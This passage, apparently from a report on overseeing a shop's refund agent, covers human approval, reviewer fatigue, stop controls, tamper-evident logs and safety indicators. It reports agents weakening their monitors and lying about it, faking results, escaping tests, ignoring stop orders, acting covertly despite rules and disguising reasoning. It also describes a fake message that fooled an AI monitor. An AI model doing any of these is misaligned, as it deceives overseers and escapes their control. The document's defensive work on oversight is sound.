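With 302.7 flags a day and the correct error rates, the formula gives three harmful calls. But if the shop put the false-alarm rate at 0.95 percent when it was really 1 percent, the formula would give 20. The number of false alarms also varies by about 17 from day to day by chance, so the formula is of little use when harmful calls are this rare.

The formula fails completely for a monitor that never flags anything, like the gate on the ordering agent. The gate would have flagged nothing whether the conversations contained 23 defects or none, and only the human review could show which was true.

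## Human approval and the power to stop the agent

When the monitor flags one of the refund agent's calls, a person may have to decide whether to allow it. People may also need to stop the agent and undo what it has done. Before release, the shop can test that the approval step and the stop control work, but not how carefully staff will use them after three months of mostly false alarms.

### Four forms of human control

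Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks together with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results afterwards. Once an agent is running, its operator can choose among four arrangements:

| Form | At the shop | Workload | Main weakness |
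|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Staff confirm each tool call | 30,000 decisions a day, or 83 hours at ten seconds each | People stop reading |
| Approving consequential actions | Staff confirm large refunds and flagged calls | Depends on the threshold | Harm from an action nobody considered consequential |
| Watching and interrupting | Staff follow live cases and step in | One call every three seconds | The agent may act before anyone reacts |
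| Reviewing batches afterwards | Staff check yesterday's refunds | As much as the shop chooses | The money has already gone |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, recommend matching the form of approval to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. However, if an agent has memory, its good record comes from earlier configurations and may not apply to the current one. For example, a shop that stopped reviewing damage claims on Tuesday, after a month without errors, would have missed the error in Wednesday's teapot claim.

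### What a test of the approval step leaves open

Suppose refunds above 100 dollars need approval. In a test system, the shop can request a 150-dollar refund and confirm that the payment service holds the money until an authorised person agrees. It can also reject a request, leave one unanswered, and try to approve one from the wrong account. The results stay valid until the software changes. But these tests would not detect a reviewer who approves every request without reading it.

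Experiments with human reviewers give very different catch rates. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that Claude Code's automatic classifier let through, so using both would have raised the classifier's catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. Anthropic published the result while announcing that the classifier would become the default.

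Reviewers' decisions depend heavily on what the approval screen shows them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file it now asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal. With a conventional prompt, reviewers approved 55.0 percent of unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds. When the screen showed the user's original restriction and linked the request to the file's history, they approved 24.2 percent and took 33.2 seconds. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 percent instead of 91.7. A plain log with the same facts in time order achieved most of the improvement, with 32.5 percent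 of unsafe requests approved, and the gap between the log and the linked version could be due to chance.

If the refund agent's prompt reads only "Refund 60 dollars?", the person approving it cannot see that the photo is missing or read the note that the agent relied on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect.

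People don't necessarily review an agent's actions more carefully when they are asked about fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40 percent of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

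Yan recruited part of the second group separately, so the groups may have differed. Participants may also have welcomed some of the extra actions, since all 31 who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call.

### Fifteen reviewer-hours a day

The monitor in the earlier example raises about 300 alarms a day. At three minutes each, they take 15 hours to review. Two people could do this in seven and a half hours each, but only if they took no breaks and never had to wait for the next alarm.

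Real alarms arrive unevenly. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents while they run, models human review as a queue in which the wait grows without limit as the workload approaches capacity. In the simplest textbook version, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from alarm to decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of alarms per hour and μ the number a reviewer can handle. If the shop operates around the clock, λ is 12.5 and μ is 20, so the average is eight minutes. At 18 alarms an hour it is 30 minutes, at 19 it is an hour, and at 20 the queue never settles. To keep the average at eight minutes, the shop has to pay for 24 hours of staffing to get 15 hours of work done.

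The formula assumes that a reviewer's 200th decision is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead models a reviewer who tires:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth review, and C is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. With C at 50, one person reviewing all 300 alarms would catch 39 percent of the dangerous actions among them. Three people with 100 alarms each would catch 76 percent, and six people with 50 each would catch them all.

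In Turan's simulation with C at 25, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the software sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42 percent when it sent only 64 percent of actions. An attacker can exploit this reviewer fatigue by burying one bad request among harmless ones. After 50 harmless requests, the bad one succeeded 40 percent of the time if the software sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, and never if it sent 26 percent. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the shop can't use these numbers to set its staffing level.

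Review capacity also depends on what reviewers know. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that reviewers need expertise in the subject as well as skill at sorting alerts. A temporary worker hired for the Christmas rush may clear alarms quickly without knowing which damage claims the policy covers.

### When the queue overflows

Suppose the shop can afford only ten reviewer-hours a day. Staff review 200 alarms and leave 100, which on average include 0.9 of the 2.7 harmful calls that the monitor catches. The shop has to decide in advance what its software does with the rest:

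| Response | Claim that no flagged call goes ahead without review | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve by default | False every day | Harmful calls that go through rise from 0.3 to 1.2 a day, even if reviewers never err |
| Wait | Still true | The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 700 after a week |
| Stop taking new cases | Still true | The agent can handle only about 1,300 cases a day, and staff have to handle the others |

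Besanson's design and Zabolotnii's gates both block an action when nobody answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When alarms exceed that load, the software should slow the work or pause less important agents, unless the operator adds reviewers. The shop can test its chosen response before release by putting 1,000 artificial alarms in the queue, but it can learn how often the queue fills only from live operation.

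Staff can also prevent an overflow by rushing. If they spend two minutes on each alarm instead of three, they can clear all 300 in ten hours. The records would show that a person had reviewed every flagged call, but the reviews would be weaker evidence. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them.

### Approval fatigue and experienced users

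*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reported on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers reach through Anthropic's public interface. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

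Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent also paused to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than on the simplest ones (87 percent). Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

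Interrupting an agent more often doesn't necessarily make up for requiring approval less often. Users have more to interrupt when a turn has no approval prompts, and the study doesn't show how many harmful actions they let pass. Anthropic's newer figures, from August 2026, are less reassuring, with users approving 97 percent of permission prompts and starting 25 percent of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

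Only about one in 112 of the shop's alarms is correct, so a perfect reviewer would approve about 99 percent of flagged calls. The 97 percent approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. The 13.6 percent catch rate is much stronger evidence of fatigue. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they may pay more attention when deciding on a whole task than on a single command.

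Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

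Human involvement in Claude Code has since declined further. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The finding about experienced users gives little support to having shop staff watch the refund agent. A programmer who interrupts Claude Code knows the task and often sees the result, while the shop's staff would be following 2,000 strangers' cases a day. The staff also may not notice their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a study of 12 people that users often didn't recognise reduced oversight as it happened.

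### Stopping the agent

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. To a model, such a message is just more text, so a stop control has to act on the software around it. Bengio and colleagues recommend placing the control where the agent can't alter it and providing several levels of intervention. For the refund agent, these could be:

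- Slow: the payment service accepts only ten refunds an hour.
- Pause: the agent finishes its open cases and takes no new ones.
- Isolate: the shop cancels the agent's payment credential, but the agent can still read orders.
- Terminate: the shop ends every run and cancels all credentials.

Staff can use the milder levels on weak evidence, because a false alarm then costs little.

The shop can practice stopping the agent before release. Staff start 50 test cases, let them reach different stages, and terminate the agent. They measure how long after termination the last tool call occurs and check that no scheduled retry or second agent continues the work. They then repeat the test with the model's service unresponsive and the usual operator absent. Testing the agent's own stop command might also have revealed the fault that kept an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from ending its security exercise.

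The drill measures only part of the delay that matters:

loss = loss per hour × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a bad note leads the agent to pay a forbidden 60-dollar refund in 10 percent of cases, which costs the shop 500 dollars an hour. If the agent halts five seconds after someone orders it to stop, the shop loses less than a dollar in that time. But Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, and the same delay would cost the shop 1,000 dollars. An announced drill can't measure how long people take to notice a problem, because everyone is already waiting for the alarm.

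### Reversing what it has done

Stopping the agent doesn't recall an email it has sent or a payment that has reached the customer's bank. Irreversible actions made up 0.8 percent of Anthropic's sample, but that figure would be a poor estimate for the shop. If the refund agent sends one email per case, emails alone make up about 7 percent of its calls.

Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that an operator can undo them as a unit. If the agent wrongly issued a refund for a kettle, the shop would delete the note, cancel the refund if the money hadn't left, and send the customer a correction. The shop can rehearse these steps on test orders, though not the customer's reaction to the correction.

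If the payment service held every refund for an hour, staff could cancel it during that time. Besanson treats a referral to a human as a failure if the wait lasts until the action can no longer be reversed. In the queue model above, fewer than one decision in 1,000 would take longer than an hour at 12.5 alarms an hour, but 37 percent would at 19 alarms an hour.

### Measuring human control in operation

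The shop can collect five measures while the agent runs:

| Measure | How to collect it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Time from opening a case to deciding | The reviewer leaves the case open while doing something else |
| Rejection rate | Rejections divided by decisions | A low rate fits a good agent or an inattentive reviewer |
| Detection of inserted cases | Known bad cases caught, divided by those inserted | Inserted cases are easier to spot than real ones |
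| Time from alarm to halt | Timestamps from real alarms and unannounced drills | The harmful action raised no alarm |
| Share of effects reversed | Money recovered and records restored, divided by the total affected | Nobody found some of the effects |

Inserting test cases is the most direct way to test reviewers' attention. Five a day would add 15 minutes of review and produce 150 results a month. If staff caught 120, their catch rate would be 80 percent, with a plausible range of about 73 to 86 percent. The software must discard any approval of an inserted case so that no money moves. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people judge past cases with ample time, then comparing the results with decisions made under a normal workload. The difference shows how many more failures people miss because of the workload.

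Yu and colleagues propose a second check on anyone who approves many actions in a row. At the shop, this check would often flag good reviewers, because even a reviewer who makes no mistakes has a 41 percent chance of correctly approving 100 alarms in a row.

The shop can also use the detection rate to estimate how many harmful calls still go through. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the 2.7 harmful calls flagged each day, they approve about 0.5. The monitor misses another 0.3, so about 0.8 harmful calls go through each day, compared with three if the shop had neither control. This estimate assumes that real cases are no harder to spot than inserted ones, and the shop has to update it when reviewers leave or their workload changes.

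## Records of what the agent did

The shop can calculate catch rates, halting times and recovered money only from its records of what the agent did. If those records omit some refunds or attribute some to the wrong agent, the figures will be wrong, and the shop won't be able to tell from the figures alone.

### One refund in two records

A stranger should be able to reconstruct what happened and why from the record alone. Zabolotnii lists 17 fields that software should save for each step a high-risk agent takes, including the versions of rules and components in use, the result of every gate and the outcome of any human review. The table below groups similar information under eight headings and shows it for Friday's refund for the cracked kettle. The last column shows what a basic payment log might hold.

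| | Complete record | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Request sent Friday 14:32:07, reply received 14:32:08 | Friday 14:32 |
| Identity | Refund agent, case 5117, step 13, with a credential for this order only | "shop-service" |
| Configuration | Dated model version, temperature 1, instructions version 12, permissions version 4, payment tool version 3.1, notes as of 14:31 | Nothing |
| Input | Everything the model had read: an email with no attachment, the order, policy version 7 and Wednesday's note about the teapot | Nothing |
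| Tool call | Refund 60 dollars to the original card, request number 88214 | Refund 60 dollars |
| Result | Accepted, with the payment service's reference number | Success |
| Rule outcomes | 200-dollar limit satisfied; photo rule not yet in force | Nothing |
| Approval | Not required for refunds up to 100 dollars | Nothing |

A stranger reading the complete record can see that the customer attached no photo, that the policy required one, and that the model had read Wednesday's note before it paid. If the note includes the number of the case that produced it, the stranger can also trace the note to the teapot case. This gives the shop what it needs to test whether the note caused the payment, though it doesn't prove that it did.

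The short record fits at least five explanations. The agent may have skipped the photo by chance, followed the note, run on a new model, or read a courier's report of a crushed box. An employee may also have issued the refund by hand. No analysis of this record can narrow these down, because the shop didn't save the information that would distinguish them.

In Zabolotnii's scheme, a blank reviewer field means that nobody has taken up the review, never that someone approved the action. Zabolotnii also treats a missing record as a failure in operation, not as paperwork to complete later. The shop could enforce this by having its software write one entry before each payment request and another when the reply arrives. If the first write fails, the software doesn't send the request. If the payment service's confirmation gets lost, the first entry has no matching second entry, and staff know to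 check before anyone pays again.

### Records split between firms and accounts

The records of a single refund are split between several companies. The shop has the agent's log, the model's supplier knows which version answered, the payment service knows whether the money left, and the courier knows what happened to the parcel. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem at a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Even if the bank pays to log everything, several companies hold the data and don't share it. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format that covers which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed.

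Without a shared request number, an investigator would have to match the shop's log with the supplier's by time. The agent makes a call every 2.9 seconds on average. If the two clocks could differ by up to two seconds in either direction, the investigator would have to search a four-second window, which contains 1.4 calls on average. Many matches would therefore be uncertain. Sending the same number to both companies with each request avoids this problem.

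Shared accounts cause a different gap in the records. If the refund agent, a translation agent and three members of staff all sign in to the payment service as "shop-service", the shop can't tell from the service's log which of them issued a refund. It also can't cancel access for one of them without cancelling it for all.

Separate accounts show who acted, but not who authorised the action. *Accountable partial understanding* points out that one person may request a change, a model may write it, an automatic test may check it and another person may approve it. When an agent gives the approval, nobody is responsible for it unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. If a second agent approves the refund agent's payments, the record should therefore name the manager who authorised the second agent to approve them.

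Suppliers can change a model or tool without changing its name, so the shop should also save the version of each tool and, where the supplier offers one, the dated version of the model.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

An employee hiding a mistake, an intruder, or an agent with access to the storage may later change a record. Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents anyone from altering or deleting old ones, until somebody with administrative control switches the restriction off. A hash chain makes changes detectable even after the restriction is off.

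A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and with a good one nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. Let e_i be the i-th entry in the log and H the hash function. The software computes a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

If someone changes Friday's refund from 60 dollars to 50, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can recalculate the chain and find that their copy no longer matches.

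An intruder who controls the whole log could change an entry, recalculate the later hashes and leave a consistent chain. The shop therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside, such as its accountant. If it sends one every hour, an intruder can secretly rewrite only what has happened since the last copy, or about 1,250 calls. A mismatch reveals tampering but doesn't recover the original entry, so the shop also needs a backup.

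An intact chain doesn't prove that its entries were true when written. If the agent writes "photo received" and no photo exists, the chain preserves the false entry. The ordinary software that carries out each call should therefore write the entries, not the agent. The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. To find missing entries, the shop needs a source outside its own log, such as the payment service's statement, which it can compare with the log each night. If the statement lists 1,204 refunds and the log lists 1,203, one refund is missing from the log.

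In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) recommends protecting the systems that record and display an agent's actions as carefully as any other security-critical system. Rein considers current agents relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the logs. But such evidence is useful only if the agent can't tamper with it.

Rein also recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted input. One reason is that text in a record can mislead another AI model that reads it. Zabolotnii cites a system in which a model scored each tool call for danger, and software halted any call scoring 3 or more out of 10 until a person decided whether to allow it. When the system's developers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was below 3. A record should therefore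 identify the sender of each message by the channel it came through, whatever the message claims.

### The agent's own account

If staff ask the agent why it refunded the kettle, the model generates new text to answer them. It might say that the customer's description was detailed and the order was recent. *Accountable partial understanding* warns that such explanations may be made up afterwards, leave things out or misrepresent how the model reached its output. Staff can learn little from the tone, because models write almost equally fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

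Agents' reports of finished work can be unreliable too. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely used deception or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them, and that one agent falsely denied doing so when asked.

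*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a practical test for overselling. An agent fails if a user who read only its message would believe things were materially better than the evidence in the run supports. The agent's intentions don't matter. The refund agent would fail if it told a customer the money was on its way after the payment service had returned an error. The shop can apply this test only if it saves both the message and the error.

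Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is closer to the decision than a later explanation, but evidence is mixed on how well it reflects the decision. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. In some of the remaining cases, the model cited the rules correctly in its reasoning and acted covertly anyway, which could mislead a reviewer who saw only the citation.

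The same study shows that a model's written reasoning affects what it does, though the reasoning didn't reveal the whole cause of its actions. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they added such remarks, covert actions became rarer.

A model might also disguise its reasoning on purpose. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a March 2026 study by OpenAI and several universities, which tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could change their written reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, so deliberate disguise would have been difficult for them. But these success rates don't measure whether ordinary reasoning is faithful, because a model can leave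 out what drove its choice without trying to hide anything.

Claude Mythos 5's security incident shows how large the gap can be. The model's written reasoning rarely acknowledged signs that the systems were real, although separate copies of the model recognised those signs. Written reasoning is worth saving because it suggests what the shop could investigate, but the shop has to test any explanation it finds there.

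### Running a recorded case again

If the shop replays the saved model replies and tool results through its software, it gets the same sequence every time. This can expose a fault in the software, but not what else the model might have done. To learn that, the shop has to run the model again on the saved input.

The new run will rarely match the old one word for word. Suppose a reply to a customer is 200 tokens long and each token has a 95 percent chance of coming out the same as before. The chance that the whole reply matches is

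0.95^200 ≈ 0.000035

or about one in 28,500. The agent's actions usually vary less than its wording, so the shop should count those. If the agent pays without a photo in 17 of 20 reruns of Friday's case with the teapot note, and in 2 of 20 without it, the note made the difference, whatever reason the agent gives. OpenAI plans reruns of a similar kind for its October cases, Help Net Security reports, by resampling how the agents continue from the same point.

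To come close to the original conditions, the shop has to save the exact text the model read before the step, including instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and retrieved notes. If the rerun continues past that step, the shop also needs a copy of all the notes as they stood, because the agent may search them again. Any rerun also needs the dated model version, the temperature and other settings, and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of chance draws) if the supplier lets customers set one. Even then, the supplier's hardware and batching will cause small differences.

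The shop also can't rerun the model once the supplier withdraws that version, so it shouldn't wait months to investigate. Some suppliers return the probability of each token, which the shop can save and still use after the model is withdrawn. If the logged chance of paying at once was 12 percent on Wednesday and 85 percent on Friday, the shop would know that something in Friday's input had made paying much more likely.

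### Full logging and sampling

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the cost of retaining and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for the bank. For the shop, storage alone would not be a serious problem. Suppose the agent's instructions and tool descriptions take 20 kilobytes and each step adds 2 kilobytes of text. Saving everything the model reads before each of its 15 calls takes 540 kilobytes per case, or about 1.1 gigabytes a day. Saving the instructions once per version and only the new text at each step takes 30 kilobytes per case, or 60 megabytes a day. Photographs would add more, but even at 1.1 gigabytes a day, a year of text fits on an ordinary disk.

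Analysing the records is more expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time checks for policy violations once added 23 percent to the computing cost of running its models. Anthropic cut this to about 1 percent by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on the small share it flagged. The shop could similarly record every case and analyse only some closely.

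Sampling what to record is riskier. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers may log one packet in 1,000. If the shop kept one call in 1,000 and three of its 30,000 daily calls were harmful, it would record a harmful call about once every 333 days. It would also almost never record a complete trajectory. Even if it kept one call in ten, the chance of keeping all 15 calls in a case would be one in a quadrillion. A shop that samples should therefore choose whole cases after they end, when it knows the outcome.

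Suppose the shop keeps the full text of every case with a flagged call and a random 1 percent of the others. With the monitor described earlier, it would keep at most 320 or so of its 2,000 daily cases, including on average 2.7 of the 3 harmful calls. The random cases are enough to estimate how often the monitor misses something. But the shop will have discarded 99 percent of the cases the monitor didn't flag, and if a customer's bank queries a refund from one of them a month later, the shop will have little to investigate.

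Privacy is a stronger reason than storage to keep less data. Full records of 730,000 cases a year contain names, addresses and photographs of people's homes. Srikumar and Nguyen want the common format to specify from the start what companies log, who can read the logs and how long companies keep them.

Deleting personal data, such as an email, from a hash-chained log would break the chain. Zabolotnii's record avoids this by holding a hash of the input instead of the input, so the shop can store the email elsewhere and delete it later without affecting the chain. Short items such as phone numbers need a random string added before hashing, since otherwise someone could try every possible number until the hash matched. The shop would delete that string along with the number.

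After the deletion, the shop can still prove that the agent received an email, but it can't find out what the email contained or rerun the case. How long the shop should keep the text therefore depends on how long problems take to discover. Anthropic found its fourth security incident in August, but the incident dated from January. A rule to erase transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. Where the law sets no other period, the shop could reasonably keep the full text of every case for a year, restrict who can read it, and keep the entries without personal data for longer.

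### What outside investigators need

Records inside an AI company are useful to the public only if someone independent can examine them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, so readers can tell how much the redactions might matter even though they can't check the redacted material.

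The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside experts to have more than transcripts and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An investigator who can run the model can test an explanation by rerunning the case, instead of having to rely on the agent's reasoning or the company's interpretation.

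CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Interviews matter because a log may record that someone turned off a check but not why. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. METR can't access customer data, so it may be unable to examine the full record of an incident involving a customer's agent.

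A six-day visit can explain one incident, but it's too short to show whether a company's records stay complete as its agents change. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, had recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. These would cover how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well its models are aligned.

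OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Good records can therefore let an assessor establish a finding, and publish it, without the company's confirmation.

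## Keeping the assurance case current

Logs, audits and reviewer tests give the shop new figures about its refund agent every day. The shop has to decide in advance which figures count for or against each claim in its assurance case, because otherwise it can explain away any bad figure.

### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that bears on one claim in the assurance case. Crossing the threshold counts against the claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Ordinary performance figures are not linked to a claim in this way. The refund agent's average reply time may matter to the business, but no reply time would show that the agent pays forbidden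 refunds.

Some indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as a car's accidents. UL 4600 calls these lagging. Leading indicators give early warning, such as the number of objects that a car's software recognises with low confidence. Suppose the shop claims that its agent makes fewer than 1 forbidden refund per 1,000 cases, which is 14 a week. It could use three indicators:

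| Indicator | Kind | Claim it bears on | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests that the monitor blocks because a damage claim has no photo | Early warning | The agent asks for a photo when the policy requires one | More than 3 in the last 100 damage claims without a photo |
| Refund requests the agent makes before it opens the policy | Early warning | The agent checks the policy before it pays | More than 20 a day |
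| Forbidden refunds that staff confirm | Count of harm | The agent makes fewer than 1 forbidden refund per 1,000 cases | 14 or more in a week |

Suppose 20 damage claims a day arrive without a photo, and Wednesday's teapot note raises the share the agent tries to pay anyway from 1 to 20 percent. The agent then makes about four such requests a day, so the number of blocked requests will probably cross its threshold within a day. Without a monitor, if the agent paid all four each day, the count of harm would take until the fourth day to reach 14, even if staff found every forbidden refund.

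An indicator can also cross its threshold by chance. An agent that makes 0.9 forbidden refunds per 1,000 cases satisfies the shop's claim, but it would still make 14 or more in nearly 40 percent of weeks. A breach is therefore a reason to investigate and doesn't prove the claim false. A real breach can also go unnoticed, because an indicator falls to zero if its data stops arriving. Herd and colleagues mention earlier work that adds monitors for the indicators themselves. They also recommend placing early warnings and counts of harm under separate sub-claims, so that one fault doesn't count twice.

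### From counts to belief

In an argument written only in words, a breach either defeats a claim or leaves it unchanged, and a good month has no visible effect. Herd and colleagues use numbers instead. Their method rests on subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three parts add up to 1. If r is the number of successes, s the number of failures and W a prior weight, then

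belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. With a larger W, it takes more observations to reduce the uncertainty.

Herd and colleagues use the example of software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Adding W, which is 2, gives a total of 2,442, so belief is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. The uncertainty is small because the sample is large. The formula for uncertainty uses only the sample size, so the result would be the same if every test picture showed a sunny day. Herd and colleagues therefore add some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the data.

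During operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software missed at least half of the cones within a set distance, and otherwise as a success. By the same formulas, nine successes and one violation give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.083 and an uncertainty of 0.167. The method then updates the original claim in two steps:

1. Cumulative fusion combines the new opinion with the old one, as independent evidence about the same claim. When both opinions use the same W, this amounts to adding the counts. With 2,343 successes and 107 failures, belief is still 0.956.
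2. A penalty moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the new window's disbelief, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If the share that moves is 0.083, belief falls to 0.876 and disbelief rises to 0.123.

A window without violations has no disbelief, so the penalty has no effect and belief rises, but only slightly. After this one bad frame, the software would need about 4,400 clean frames in a row to bring belief back to 0.956.

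Herd and colleagues tested the method on cone detection in a driving simulator, not on an AI agent. Belief fell when the software missed several cones, probably because something blocked the view, and then slowly recovered. A short night-time run left more uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. The simulator gave the monitor the true number of cones, so the monitor could detect every miss. The shop has no equivalent record of forbidden refunds and learns of them only through audits and complaints.

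The method also adds counts of cones from before use to counts of frames from operation, and a frame is a success even if the software missed a third of the cones in it. A team that adopts the method should count the same event before and after release.

### Comparison with a Bayesian update

A standard Bayesian update would only add the counts. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the estimated rate is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). For the cone detector, this is 0.9562 before the bad window and 0.9560 after it. The estimate barely changes because the calculation treats the bad frame as one more result from an unchanged process, after 2,440 others. The penalty is useful because a violation may indicate that the process has changed.

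A Bayesian calculation can respond just as quickly if it includes that possibility. Suppose the refund agent normally skips the photo in 1 percent of damage claims that need one, and the shop sees a 1 percent chance that a new note has raised this to 50 percent. If the agent then skips a photo, the probability that the note has had this effect becomes

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

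One skipped photo raised it from 1 percent to 34 percent. The shop has to guess the two 1 percents and the 50 percent, but anyone can see and dispute those guesses. The penalty doesn't require them, but the belief it produces no longer estimates the success rate. If every window of ten frames contained one violation, belief would fall below 0.5 after eight windows, even though 90 percent of the frames were fine.

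The penalty also depends on the length of the window. One violation in 100 frames would lower belief only to 0.948, compared with 0.876 for one in ten. A shop that could choose the window after a violation could reduce the penalty by choosing a long one.

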